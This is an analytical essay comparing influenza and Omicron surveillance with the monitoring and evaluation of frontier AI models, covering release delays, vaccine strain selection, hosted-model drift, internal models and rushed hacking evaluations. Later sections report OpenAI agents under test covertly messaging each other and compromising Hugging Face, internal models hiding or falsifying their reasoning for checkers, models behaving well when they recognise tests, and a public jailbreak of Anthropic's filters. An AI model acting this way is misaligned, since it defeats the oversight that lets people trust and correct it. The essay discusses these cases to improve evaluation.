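An AI developer can release a withheld model later, but it can't take back parameters it has published. This favours restricting a model first and investigating afterwards, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The drawback is that software developers outside Project Glasswing had to defend their own products without the model. If no wave of attacks follows, it will also be hard to tell whether the restriction worked or the danger was small. Epidemiologists can often compare places that responded differently to the same variant, but Mythos Preview had only one developer and one release.

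### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a fixed delay. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. It rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

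Under the proposal, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build more advanced ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The newspaper also reports that METR, a non-profit that assesses Anthropic's models, found that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

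The wait is meant to slow that loop, but it would also leave time for evidence to arrive. The delays for disease and AI give a sense of how much:

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First known Omicron sample | WHO's designation, based on growth | 17 |
| First known Omicron sample | Hospital data used by Wolter and colleagues | 42 |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview | Epoch AI's review | 65 |
| First known Omicron sample | WHO's brief of 21 January | 73 |
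| First known Alpha sample | Warning about higher mortality | 124 |
| Start of the novice trial | Publication | 237 |

Anthropic's 14 days are shorter than every delay in the table. A 90-day wait would have been long enough for a review like Epoch AI's and for the main findings on Omicron, but not for the warning about Alpha's mortality or the novice trial.

Hospital data on Omicron accumulated because the virus was infecting people, but a model that a company holds back produces almost no evidence about real harm, however long the wait. Anthropic's rule covers only research aimed at improving future models, so its staff can still use a new model for other work and may notice problems. Otherwise, the wait gives evaluators more time for tests, which are valuable but measure capability more than severity. Evaluators would learn more about how people use a model if it were released to a small,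 closely watched group, as in Project Glasswing.

Critics also doubt that the wait would slow AI much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the proposal into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The delays are short because developers would keep working with their previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on one speculative forecasting model, but this reasoning seems sound, and it makes the wait easier to defend as time for testing than as a way to slow AI.

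Even a short delay sets a company back if its competitors don't delay too. Anthropic has separately postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A legal requirement would make other American companies delay too, but not their competitors abroad.

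If the aim is to learn how dangerous a model is, the wait should end when evaluators finish an agreed set of tests rather than on a fixed date. Those tests could include a trial like the one with novices. Its laboratory sessions took 57 days, so a similar trial would fit within 90 days if the researchers recruited participants and wrote their analysis plan before the developer finished training the model.

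## Choosing defences months before the threat arrives

A wait of 60 or 90 days leaves time for tests, but some defences take longer to build. A flu vaccine takes about six months to make, so experts have to decide what goes into it before they know which viruses will spread the following winter. WHO organises that decision through the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, a network of laboratories.

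CDC's *Selecting Viruses for the Seasonal Influenza Vaccine* describes how the network works. Clinics swab patients, and 152 national influenza centres test the samples. These centres send representative viruses to WHO collaborating centres in Atlanta, London, Melbourne, Tokyo and Beijing for detailed study. Two more centres, in Memphis and in Koltsovo, Russia, study flu viruses from animals.

Only a tiny fraction of the samples tested for influenza are ever considered for use in vaccines. In an average recent year, American clinical laboratories tested more than 4.2 million specimens. CDC sequenced about 11,800 viruses from the United States and abroad, measured how antibodies react to about 2,400, and prepared about 70 for possible use in vaccines. Coverage is also uneven. In 2019, only eight of the world's 17 influenza zones sent the collaborating centres enough specimens to identify new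 variants reliably before a vaccine meeting.

The centres' directors and other experts meet every February to choose vaccine strains for the next northern winter, and every September for the next southern one. They recommend one strain each for H1N1, H3N2 and influenza B, and each country then decides what to license.

### From a swab to a syringe

WHO recommended the H3N2 strain A/Darwin/1415/2025 for this winter's cell-grown vaccines in the northern hemisphere. The name gives the virus type, the place the sample came from, the sample number and the year. Sequencing put the virus in subclade K, a recent branch of the H3N2 family tree.

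To measure how different two flu viruses look to the immune system, a laboratory infects a ferret that has never had flu with one of them and later collects its blood serum, which contains antibodies against that one strain. Flu viruses make red blood cells clump together, and antibodies that bind to the virus prevent this. A technician dilutes the serum in twofold steps and records the titre, which is the highest dilution that still prevents clumping. If a serum has a titre of 320 against its own strain and 40 against the other virus, the titre has fallen eightfold, or three dilution steps.

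WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) gives such results for six recent subclade K viruses:

| Ferret serum raised against | Used in | Titre against its own strain | Titres against six K viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/Croatia/10136RV/2023 | Northern vaccine, 2025–26 | 320 | 40 or less |
| A/Sydney/1359/2024 | Southern vaccine, 2026 | 320 | 80 to 160 |
| A/Darwin/1415/2025 | Northern vaccine, 2026–27 | 640 | 320 to 1,280 |

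The experts also look at serum from vaccinated people. For the February 2026 meeting, laboratories tested 15 serum panels from children, adults and older adults.

Most wild flu viruses grow too poorly for mass production, so another laboratory mixes the chosen virus with a fast-growing one. It looks for offspring with the chosen virus's surface proteins and the fast-growing virus's internal genes. The result is a candidate vaccine virus. Growing it in hens' eggs can cause further mutations, so WHO recommends a separate strain, A/Darwin/1454/2025, for egg-based vaccines.

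*Understanding the Implications of Delaying Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Recommendations* (Rockman and Laurie, 2025) describes the remaining steps. Manufacturers usually need three or four weeks to prepare the candidate virus and check how well it grows. Then they produce the vaccine, test its strength and fill the syringes, and the first doses reach patients 22 to 26 weeks after WHO's decision. Manufacturing therefore determines how far ahead WHO must decide. The world makes about 1.5 billion doses a year, 89% of them in eggs.

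Postponing the decision by a month would shorten manufacturers' production time by more than a month. Laboratories prepare likely candidates before each meeting, but they probably wouldn't have one ready for a strain that emerged just beforehand. Rockman and Laurie estimate that a four-week delay would cut the northern production period from 25 weeks to between 15 and 17. They work for the vaccine maker CSL Seqirus, which has an interest in early decisions, but they also cite a delay in 2019, when WHO postponed its H3N2 choice by four weeks and production of that component started five to seven weeks late.

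The two researchers' own figures suggest that mRNA flu vaccines would be ready sooner than current ones, although the researchers expect both to take about the same time. Updated mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 became available 11 to 17 weeks after WHO's advice, at least five weeks faster than the usual flu timetable, but their makers had done much of the work beforehand.

### Subclade K arrives between meetings

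In February 2025, WHO chose H3N2 vaccine strains from a branch called J.2 for the coming northern winter. CDC first identified subclade K that June (Maloney, Reeves and colleagues, 2026, *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness*). Reports of its rapid rise came from the southern hemisphere in August. *Assessment of human immunity to A/H3N2 influenza subclade K during 2025 emergence* (Harvey, Welsh and colleagues, 2026) found that K made up about 30% of H3N2 sequences by September and more than 90% by November.

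| Meeting | H3N2 choice | Position of subclade K |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | J.2, for the northern winter of 2025–26 | Not yet identified |
| September 2025 | J.2.4, for the southern winter of 2026 | About 30% of H3N2 sequences |
| February 2026 | K, for the northern winter of 2026–27 | Dominant in many countries |
| September 2026 | K again, for the southern winter of 2027 | Still most H3N2 viruses |

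In September 2025, WHO recommended strains from K's parent branch for the southern hemisphere (*Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines*, 2025). Ferret serum raised against those strains recognised many K viruses well, so the southern hemisphere got a partial match. The northern hemisphere had to wait for the February meeting and then for production, so its first matching doses came in August or September 2026, 14 or 15 months after CDC identified the virus. The update was still useful despite the delay, because the experts kept the same H3N2 strains in September (CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*) and K was still the most common form of H3N2 in October (Gavi's *How bad will the upcoming flu season be?*).

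England's flu season began in October 2025, the earliest start since 2003–04 apart from pandemics. Kirsebom, Thompson and colleagues tested ten subclade K viruses against ferret serum (*Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025*, 2025). Titres fell more than 32-fold with serum raised against the egg-grown vaccine strain, and at least eightfold with serum raised against the cell-grown one. Experts consider changing a vaccine when titres fall roughly eightfold. Ruth Harvey, who led the study of human immunity, told Gavi that "it was fair to expect that it would be quite a problem" (*What happened to the feared 'subclade K' flu strain?*).

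### What human blood showed

Harvey and colleagues measured antibodies in blood from 243 people in Britain and Norway, aged 1 to 105. Most already had antibodies that recognised K, and no age group stood out as unprotected. In 25 British adults who gave blood before and after vaccination, the existing vaccine raised antibodies against every H3N2 virus tested, including K. Most of the 25 reached a titre of 40, which researchers associate with about a 50% reduction in the risk of infection.

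The ferret results differed because each ferret had been exposed to only one flu virus. A person of 40 has been exposed to many, and a new vaccine can boost antibodies from earlier infections. Separovic, Sabaiduc and colleagues (2026), in *Interim 2025/26 influenza vaccine effectiveness estimates*, suggest a more specific reason. In the late 1990s, H3N2 viruses gained sugar molecules that hid part of their surface protein from antibodies, but recent viruses, including K and the vaccine strain, have lost some of these sugars. People who first caught flu before the sugars appeared may therefore have old antibodies that work again.

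Canadian case records fit this idea. Among unvaccinated patients who saw a doctor for a respiratory illness, people aged 30 or over made up 62% of those without flu but only 33% of those with K. The explanation is still a hypothesis, since younger people may also have caught K more often because of who they mix with.

Other blood studies gave mixed results:

- Cheng, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Population immunity, post-vaccine and post-infection antibody responses to influenza A (H3N2)*, found that human serum in Hong Kong with high titres against J.2 also reacted strongly with K.
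- Ikonen, Haveri and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced neutralising antibody responses against emerging 2025/26 influenza*, found weaker responses to K among Finnish health workers.
- *Near real-time data on the human neutralizing antibody landscape to influenza virus*, a study of 302 serum samples prepared for the February 2026 meeting, found lower titres against K in many of them.
- WHO's panels of vaccinated people often had significantly lower titres against recent H3N2 viruses than against the vaccine strain.

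These results conflict less than they seem to, because antibodies can recognise K less well than the vaccine strain and still give some protection. CIDRAP's *Antibodies elicited by the 2025-2026 influenza vaccine* describes a study of 76 people in which vaccination raised the share with antibodies against K from 11% to 39%. Their average titres were about twice as high against the vaccine strain as against K, a much smaller gap than in ferrets.

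### How well the vaccine worked

Researchers usually estimate how many illnesses a flu vaccine prevents by comparing patients who see a doctor with similar symptoms, because antibody tests can't show this. If the vaccine works, a smaller share of the patients who test positive for flu will have been vaccinated than of those who test negative.

Among the Canadian patients, 303 of 1,696 people with H3N2 had been vaccinated, compared with 739 of 2,752 people without flu. The odds of vaccination were therefore 303 / 1,393 = 0.218 in the first group and 739 / 2,013 = 0.367 in the second:

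1 − (0.218 / 0.367) = 0.41

After adjusting for age and other differences, Separovic and colleagues estimated the vaccine's effectiveness at 40%. The table compares this with other early estimates from the same winter.

| Patients | Illness | Effectiveness (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, all ages | Doctor's visit with H3N2 | 40% (28 to 49) |
| Canada, all ages | Doctor's visit with K | 37% (20 to 50) |
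| United States, children | Outpatient visit with H3N2 | 35% (17 to 49) |
| United States, adults | Outpatient visit with any flu | 34% (31 to 38) |
| United States, adults | Hospital stay with any flu | 30% (21 to 38) |
| Beijing | Outpatient visit with any flu | 23.5% (11.7 to 33.7) |
| Suzhou, China | Outpatient visit with any flu | 48% (31 to 61) |

The American figures are from Maloney and colleagues, and the Chinese ones from *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K* and *Northern Hemisphere 2025/26 influenza vaccine effectiveness*. A smaller American network estimated only 11% effectiveness against H3N2 in adults, with an interval from −18% to 33%, which includes no effect. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* (Lucaccioni, Marques and colleagues, 2026) reports European estimates of 38% to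 50% against K.

In England the vaccine was 72% to 75% effective in children but 32% to 39% effective in adults. Most vaccinated children there receive a live nasal spray, which may produce a broader immune response. These estimates cover only the first weeks after vaccination, before protection had time to fade.

The vaccine therefore did much better than the ferret results suggested, but it was still mediocre. The Canadian network has published eight other mid-season estimates for H3N2 since 2012–13. Two were below 20%, three were between 40% and 45%, and three were between 54% and 62%. Maloney and colleagues found that the American estimates were lower than in recent seasons.

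### The mismatch of 2014

Ferret tests have also given correct warnings. In February 2014 WHO chose an H3N2 strain for the northern winter vaccine, and the following month laboratories detected a group of viruses that had drifted away from it. Those viruses made up more than 80% of the H3N2 that American laboratories tested that season. The vaccine's effectiveness against H3N2 in the United States was 6%, with an interval from −5% to 17%.

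In both 2014 and 2025, a new virus appeared after the northern hemisphere's vaccine had been chosen, and it looked very different in ferret tests. Vaccine protection almost disappeared in 2014 but stayed close to normal in 2025. A health official with only the ferret results could not have predicted which would happen, which is a good reason to test human blood at the start of the season. Norwegian laboratories had collected some of the samples in Harvey's study by August 2025, but the finished paper appeared in June 2026.

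A better forecast would help more than a later decision. Rockman and Laurie cite a modelling study in which waiting longer to choose the strains would have improved the vaccine in only one of nine northern-hemisphere flu seasons. In that season, the evidence for changing the vaccine arrived three or four months after the usual selection meeting, too late for normal production.

VaxSeer, a machine-learning system that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described in 2025, tries to predict the match from the data available at the time of the meeting. One model estimates how common each virus will be next winter. Another predicts how well serum raised against each possible vaccine strain would recognise those viruses. Suppose a vaccine matches 80% of one virus group and 30% of another, and the system expects the groups to cause 60% and 40% of infections. The vaccine's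 coverage score would be:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

The researchers ran the system on ten past seasons and checked its choices against later laboratory results. For H3N2, its chosen strain was a better match than WHO's in nine seasons. For H1N1, it equalled or beat WHO in six. The H3N2 record is impressive, but the laboratory results came from ferret serum, so the system was partly learning to predict a test that would mislead experts in 2025. Its scores did correlate with measured vaccine effectiveness, which suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to ferret tests. A live trial over several seasons would be more convincing and would also show whether the chosen strains grow well enough to manufacture.

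### Preparing for the next AI model

AI developers also have to build defences before they know exactly what they will face. A filter against dangerous requests has to work on the day a model is released, and evaluators write most of their tests before they have seen the model. In one method, Anthropic's staff list the allowed and forbidden subjects. An AI model then writes thousands of example requests, some of them disguised, and staff train a filter on them. To cover a new danger, staff can change the list and retrain the filter. This involves no physical manufacturing, so it should take far less than the six months needed to produce a vaccine.

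Test suites have a harder deadline because the models improve while evaluators are writing the tasks. On the AI Security Institute's two estimates, the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 or 2.9 months. Over six months, the usual lead time for a flu vaccine, it would grow by a factor of:

2^(6 / 4.7) = 2.4, or 2^(6 / 2.9) = 4.2

An evaluator starting a six-month project should therefore include tasks at least four times as long as those the best current models can manage, or the suite may be too easy by the time it is finished.

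The International AI Safety Report is AI's closest equivalent to WHO's scheduled reviews. More than 100 experts contribute to it and about 30 countries back it. Its first two full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. It reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and which safeguards work. But it makes no policy recommendations, whereas WHO's experts end their meeting by recommending strains to manufacturers.

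A similar AI panel could name the misuse techniques that every developer's safeguards should withstand over the next six months. It should not publish all the details, because a criminal could read the list and choose a technique that isn't on it. The panel could publish the general categories and give the test cases only to developers and evaluators.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is closer to vaccination. In April 2026 it gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and so a head start on criminals in finding and repairing vulnerabilities. The participants included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access.

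The value of this head start depends on how long it lasts. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lead implies that other leading models would catch up around November 2026 if the trend continued, with an uncertainty range of July 2026 to May 2027. The head start would end sooner if someone stole the model.

| Lead time | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccine | WHO's decision | First doses | 5 to 6 |
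| Updated mRNA vaccine for COVID-19 | WHO's advice | First doses | 2.5 to 4 |
| Northern vaccine matched to K | First identification of K | First doses | 14 to 15 |
| International AI Safety Report | First full edition | Second full edition | 12 |
| Project Glasswing | Announcement | Trend catches up with Mythos Preview | 7 (3 to 13) |

Seven months is longer than a vaccine's six, but it has to cover more than finding vulnerabilities. Someone also has to confirm each one, write a repair, check that the repair breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. When Anthropic announced the project, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unrepaired. Repairing and installing probably set the lead time here, as manufacturing does for flu vaccines. If more companies had the model, they would find more vulnerabilities, but the volunteers who maintain free software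 would have no more time to repair them.

Both defences depend on people using them. By late February 2026, only about 47% of American adults had received that season's flu vaccine. A software repair protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can increase the danger to everyone else, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the vulnerability, then break into computers that still run the old one. Before publishing a repair, companies should therefore have a way to distribute it quickly.

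### Which AI tests are like the ferret test?

A ferret that has never had flu gives a clean comparison between two viruses because no earlier infection affects its antibodies, but this also makes it a poor stand-in for a person. Many tests of AI hacking ability have the same weakness. The model attacks a computer with a known flaw, usually with no alarms and no security staff to cut the connection. These tests are good for comparing two models, but they may exaggerate what either could do to a well-run bank.

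The equivalent of human serum would be a copy of a real organisation's network with its usual defences switched on. Evaluators could attack several such copies, because a hospital with old software and a large bank differ at least as much as two people's immune systems do. These tests would cost more than a set of puzzles, so evaluators could save them for models that do unusually well on the puzzles.

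Convenient tests can also make a defence look better than it is. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a test with 10,000 machine-written attempts to get around a model's safeguards, its filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. When it then invited the public to try, four people got through every level of the challenge within about a week, and one of them found a single method that worked on all the questions. The machine-written attacks were useful for comparing versions of the filter, but they couldn't represent determined people who learn from each failure.

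A developer that relies only on hacking puzzles may withhold a model that would have done little harm, and one that relies only on machine-written attacks may release a model too early. For flu, Separovic and colleagues conclude that laboratory results are helpful intermediate evidence but that only data on actual illness can confirm them. AI evaluators would likewise need to record what they predicted from each test and compare it with the misuse that investigators later find.

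### A fixed calendar without a season

WHO's calendar works because flu peaks in winter in temperate countries, so manufacturers know when people will need the vaccine. The deadline also makes laboratories send their viruses on time and forces experts to choose despite incomplete evidence. The calendar's weakness is that a virus can emerge just after a meeting, as K did.

Unlike influenza, AI misuse has no season around which to time a yearly report. The second International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview nine weeks later. If the report came out only once a year, readers would wait about ten months for the experts' assessment of Mythos Preview. The report's organisers had already recognised this problem and published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025.

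Even so, a regular review can help with threats that follow no season. At each flu meeting, WHO's experts also consider animal viruses that might cause a pandemic. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Updates Flu Vaccine in Response to Rapid Spread of New Variant* reports that in February 2026 the experts recommended developing a new candidate vaccine virus for H9N2, a bird flu that had infected 14 people in China since September. Nobody knows whether H9N2 will spread between people, but a ready candidate would save weeks if it did.

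AI monitors could use the calendar in the same way, meeting twice a year to update test suites and decide which slow defences to start building. They would also need a trigger for extra meetings, such as a new model scoring more than three months ahead of the trend on hacking or biology tests. Mythos Preview would have met that condition in April. Extra meetings would be more useful for AI than for flu, because developers can retrain a filter within the season, while a flu manufacturer that learns of a new strain in September has already filled most of its syringes.

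## Announced model releases compared with random mutation

A panel can call an extra meeting about a new AI model only if it knows that the model exists. That looks easy, because developers announce their models. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI brought out Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it published test scores and a date for releasing the parameters. Nobody does this for a flu mutation. The difference supports an optimistic argument about monitoring AI:

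1. Changes in AI arrive as releases, each with a date and a known maker.
2. Evaluators can therefore test each change before it exposes anyone to harm.
3. Monitoring AI should therefore be easier than monitoring viruses.

Some releases fit this description well, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic tested before any outsider used it. But many changes in AI have no release date, and many models reach the public before outsiders have finished testing them.

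### Changes without a release date

A hosted model runs on a company's computers, so the company can alter it without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways to do this. The company can train the model further, compress its parameters, swap in a smaller model that imitates it, or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions added to every conversation.

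Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months to find out how often hosted models change. Each time, they sent the letter "x" and asked the model for one token in reply, along with its probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers compared averages over many requests and looked for lasting shifts. In tests on models they had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of further training.

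They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, if changes happen at random, an evaluator who retests a hosted model after six months has about a 35% chance that something has changed in the meantime:

1 − e^(−0.86 × 0.5) = 0.35

Rates varied widely around the average. The researchers detected no changes in 19 OpenAI services, while services from another provider, Fireworks, changed about twice a year. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models that companies were running for customers. A downloaded copy of such a model stays the same, but customers who rent access may not get the same model every month.

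Some of these changes may be harmless, since new hardware can also shift the probabilities. Two of the providers declined to give details, and one of them said it makes changes regularly. Small changes can still matter. On three occasions in 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt, which its developer, xAI, blamed twice on rogue employees and once on a bad update.

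Open-weight models change differently because anyone can train a copy further. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face as family trees. One tree starts with an IBM language model and contains 146 descendants over five generations, many of them from outside developers. IBM's announcement covered only the original model. About a third of all the models on the site had no model card, the document that describes a model's purpose and risks.

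Researchers can partly reconstruct these lineage trees from the models' parameters. But *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every model in the family is available and that each has a single parent. The first assumption fails when an owner keeps a copy private, as a criminal probably would, and the second fails for merged models.

A model's abilities can also change without any change to the model itself. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot ran most of its own tests of K3.1 Pro inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If Anthropic improves Claude Code, Kimi may become more capable without a new release from Moonshot. Users also find new techniques independently of releases, as the public challenge to Anthropic's filters showed, and a criminal who found one would have no reason to publish it.

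### Models used only inside companies

The strongest models may have no release date. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

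Withholding a dangerous model protects the public from misuse, but it also removes most of the evidence outsiders rely on. Customers can't report incidents with a model they have never used, and independent evaluators can test it only by invitation. An index of public models, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, would show progress levelling off even if companies' internal models were improving faster than before.

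Disease surveillance has a similar limitation, because swabbing patients can't detect a virus stored in a laboratory. The H1N1 flu virus that returned in 1977 closely resembled strains from around 1950, which suggests that it had spent the years between in a laboratory freezer. Governments deal with that risk by inspecting and licensing laboratories, and a model that never leaves its developer would need similar oversight.

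Outsiders occasionally learn something about a model before its release. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been an open problem for more than 150 years. The proof showed that the model was highly capable, much as the infected travellers from Wuhan showed that the outbreak there was large. It revealed little about what else the model could do, and nothing about how closely the company was monitoring it.

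### Testing before anyone is exposed

Even when a developer announces a model, outsiders may have very little time to assess it. Moonshot made an earlier model, Kimi K3, available on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the parameters by 27 July. British and American government evaluators reported on its hacking skills on 23 July, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That was impressively quick, but it left at most four days before the parameters were due to be published, after which nobody could withdraw the model.

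The speed made the evaluation less thorough. According to TechInformed, the evaluators ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their overall estimate on a single benchmark. K3 failed to take full control in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The best models in the comparison, tested with their safeguards switched off, took full control in an average of 20.

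The outside results on K3.1 Pro came too late to affect its release. The parameters were due by 4 November, 12 days after the model became available on Moonshot's service. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) appeared about five weeks after that. Five weeks is still a short delay by the standards of virology, but the optimistic argument holds only if testing comes before release.

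An early test can also be accurate and still be a poor guide to what people will later do with a model. According to Kimi's launch post, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training. On Moonshot's own hacking test, that extra training raised the score from 33.3% to 81% in 99 days. Moonshot did this work itself, but once K3's parameters were public, any organisation with enough computing power could have tried something similar. The July assessment measured K3 as it was that month and couldn't measure what further training would add. A larger token budget can also raise a model's score without any further training.

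Testing a model can itself put people at risk, as it did in July when OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had begun passing messages to one another through a shared software store in May, and in early July they compromised the store and caused an outage. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings. OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The agents under test therefore had less supervision than the models customers were using.

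### Models that can recognise a test

Laboratory tests can mislead virologists, as the ferret results for subclade K did, but viruses, unlike some AI models, don't change their behaviour in response to being measured. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written out a misleading version for the people checking it. The sources are unnamed insiders, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

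A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them can be much harder to evaluate. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real tasks. If it behaved the same way in tests, an evaluator would need 299 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, the same as the number of samples needed to detect a variant that causes 1% of infections. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, the harm appears in only 0.1% of tests, and the evaluator needs 2,995. If it recognises every test, the harm will not appear however many tests the evaluator runs.

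Running more tests is therefore a poor remedy when a model may behave differently under test. Evaluators can make tests look more like real use, and they can compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, which requires monitoring that use. The problem affects tests of how a model chooses to behave more than tests of what it can do when it tries. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of ability, but a high score is hard to fake unless the answers have leaked.

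### What design controls

Mutations happen whether or not they help the virus, but AI developers choose what to change. They usually record their changes, so a monitor could ask them what they did and why.

People who adapt open-weight models also seem to change them in consistent directions. Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptions attached to related models, including their languages, licences and intended tasks. If each of 100 traits had a 10% chance of changing at random, a copy would differ from its parent in about 10 traits, and two copies of the same parent would differ from each other in about 19. The researchers instead found that sibling models were more alike than parent and child, which would make sense if different people made the same changes. Over generations, models tended to move from many languages to English only, and their documentation became shorter.

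Forecasters can use such trends, but shorter documentation makes the copies harder to monitor. The study measured models' descriptions rather than their abilities, and people who use the same upload tools may produce similar descriptions for very different models.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test of how much a developer controls, because Moonshot tried to hold back the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The company noticed this ability improving as general training continued, and traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the exercises. It then removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained on everything.

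The test used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
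| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material left in | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The comparison of K3.1 Pro with and without the cuts is very useful evidence, because nobody can compare a virus with the version that evolution would have produced under different rules. It shows that the cuts worked, doubling the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model on this test instead of scoring lower.

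The same figures show that the cuts achieved little overall. Full training would have added 57.2 points to K3's score, and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That is slightly too generous, because the exercises included security tasks, but most of the gain remained when Moonshot removed them. General coding skill probably explains a lot of it, since finding a flaw in a program requires understanding how it works. K3 may also have learned some of the material in its original training, before the cuts.

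A developer has much more control over what goes into training than over the traits of the resulting model. Animal breeders face a similar problem when they select for one trait and get others along with it. Someone who downloads Moonshot's K3.1 Pro can also train it on the kind of material that Moonshot left out.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending the absolute frontier of hacking ability with an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's results broadly support the claim that it was behind the frontier. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one.

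The weakness of this aim is that it limits a model's rank relative to other models but not its ability. If closed models keep improving, an open-weight model can stay five months behind them and still become more dangerous with every release. AISI found that the gap had stayed about the same while the hacking ability of openly available models had risen.

### When no region is hit first

A variant has to spread from person to person, and even Omicron took weeks to reach most of the world. K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's apps the day it was announced, and anyone with a suitable computer could download the parameters once they were public.

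Harm may lag a model's release by months, because criminals still have to hear about the model, learn to use it and choose victims. But health officials benefit in several ways from a virus's slower spread, and AI monitors lose those benefits when a model becomes available everywhere at once.

When a new variant spreads gradually, the countries it reaches later can get some warning. The southern hemisphere's reports of subclade K came two months before England's flu season, and hospitals elsewhere could read South Africa's data on Omicron before their own wards filled. If every country receives an AI model on the same day, none of them can learn from another's earlier experience with it.

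When a model is released everywhere on the same day, analysts also can't compare places that have it with places that don't. Suppose fraud complaints rise by 20% in a country that has a new voice model and by 12% in a similar country that doesn't. The model might explain the eight-point difference. If both countries got the model on the same day, complaints might rise by 20% in each, and an analyst couldn't separate its effect from that of a recession or a new website that makes complaining easier.

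Developers can release a model in stages, so that its first users serve as the equivalent of the first region a virus reaches. Project Glasswing did this for Mythos Preview, but its participants were companies defending their software, so observing them was little help in predicting what criminals would do. For a less dangerous model, a developer could give access to a random tenth of its users for a month and compare them with the rest. The developer would learn more from this than epidemiologists learn from an ordinary outbreak, because the places a virus reaches first aren't a random sample. Developers can't limit access to open weights in this way, because the first people to download them can pass them on.

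Monitors of open-weight models can also get warning from the progress of closed models. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Mythos 5, a closed model, came out on 9 June, so the estimate implied that an open-weight model would match it on those tasks between early October and early January. K3.1 Pro's parameters were due by 4 November, which is within that range. One success doesn't prove much, but nobody could have made a comparable forecast for the arrival of Omicron.

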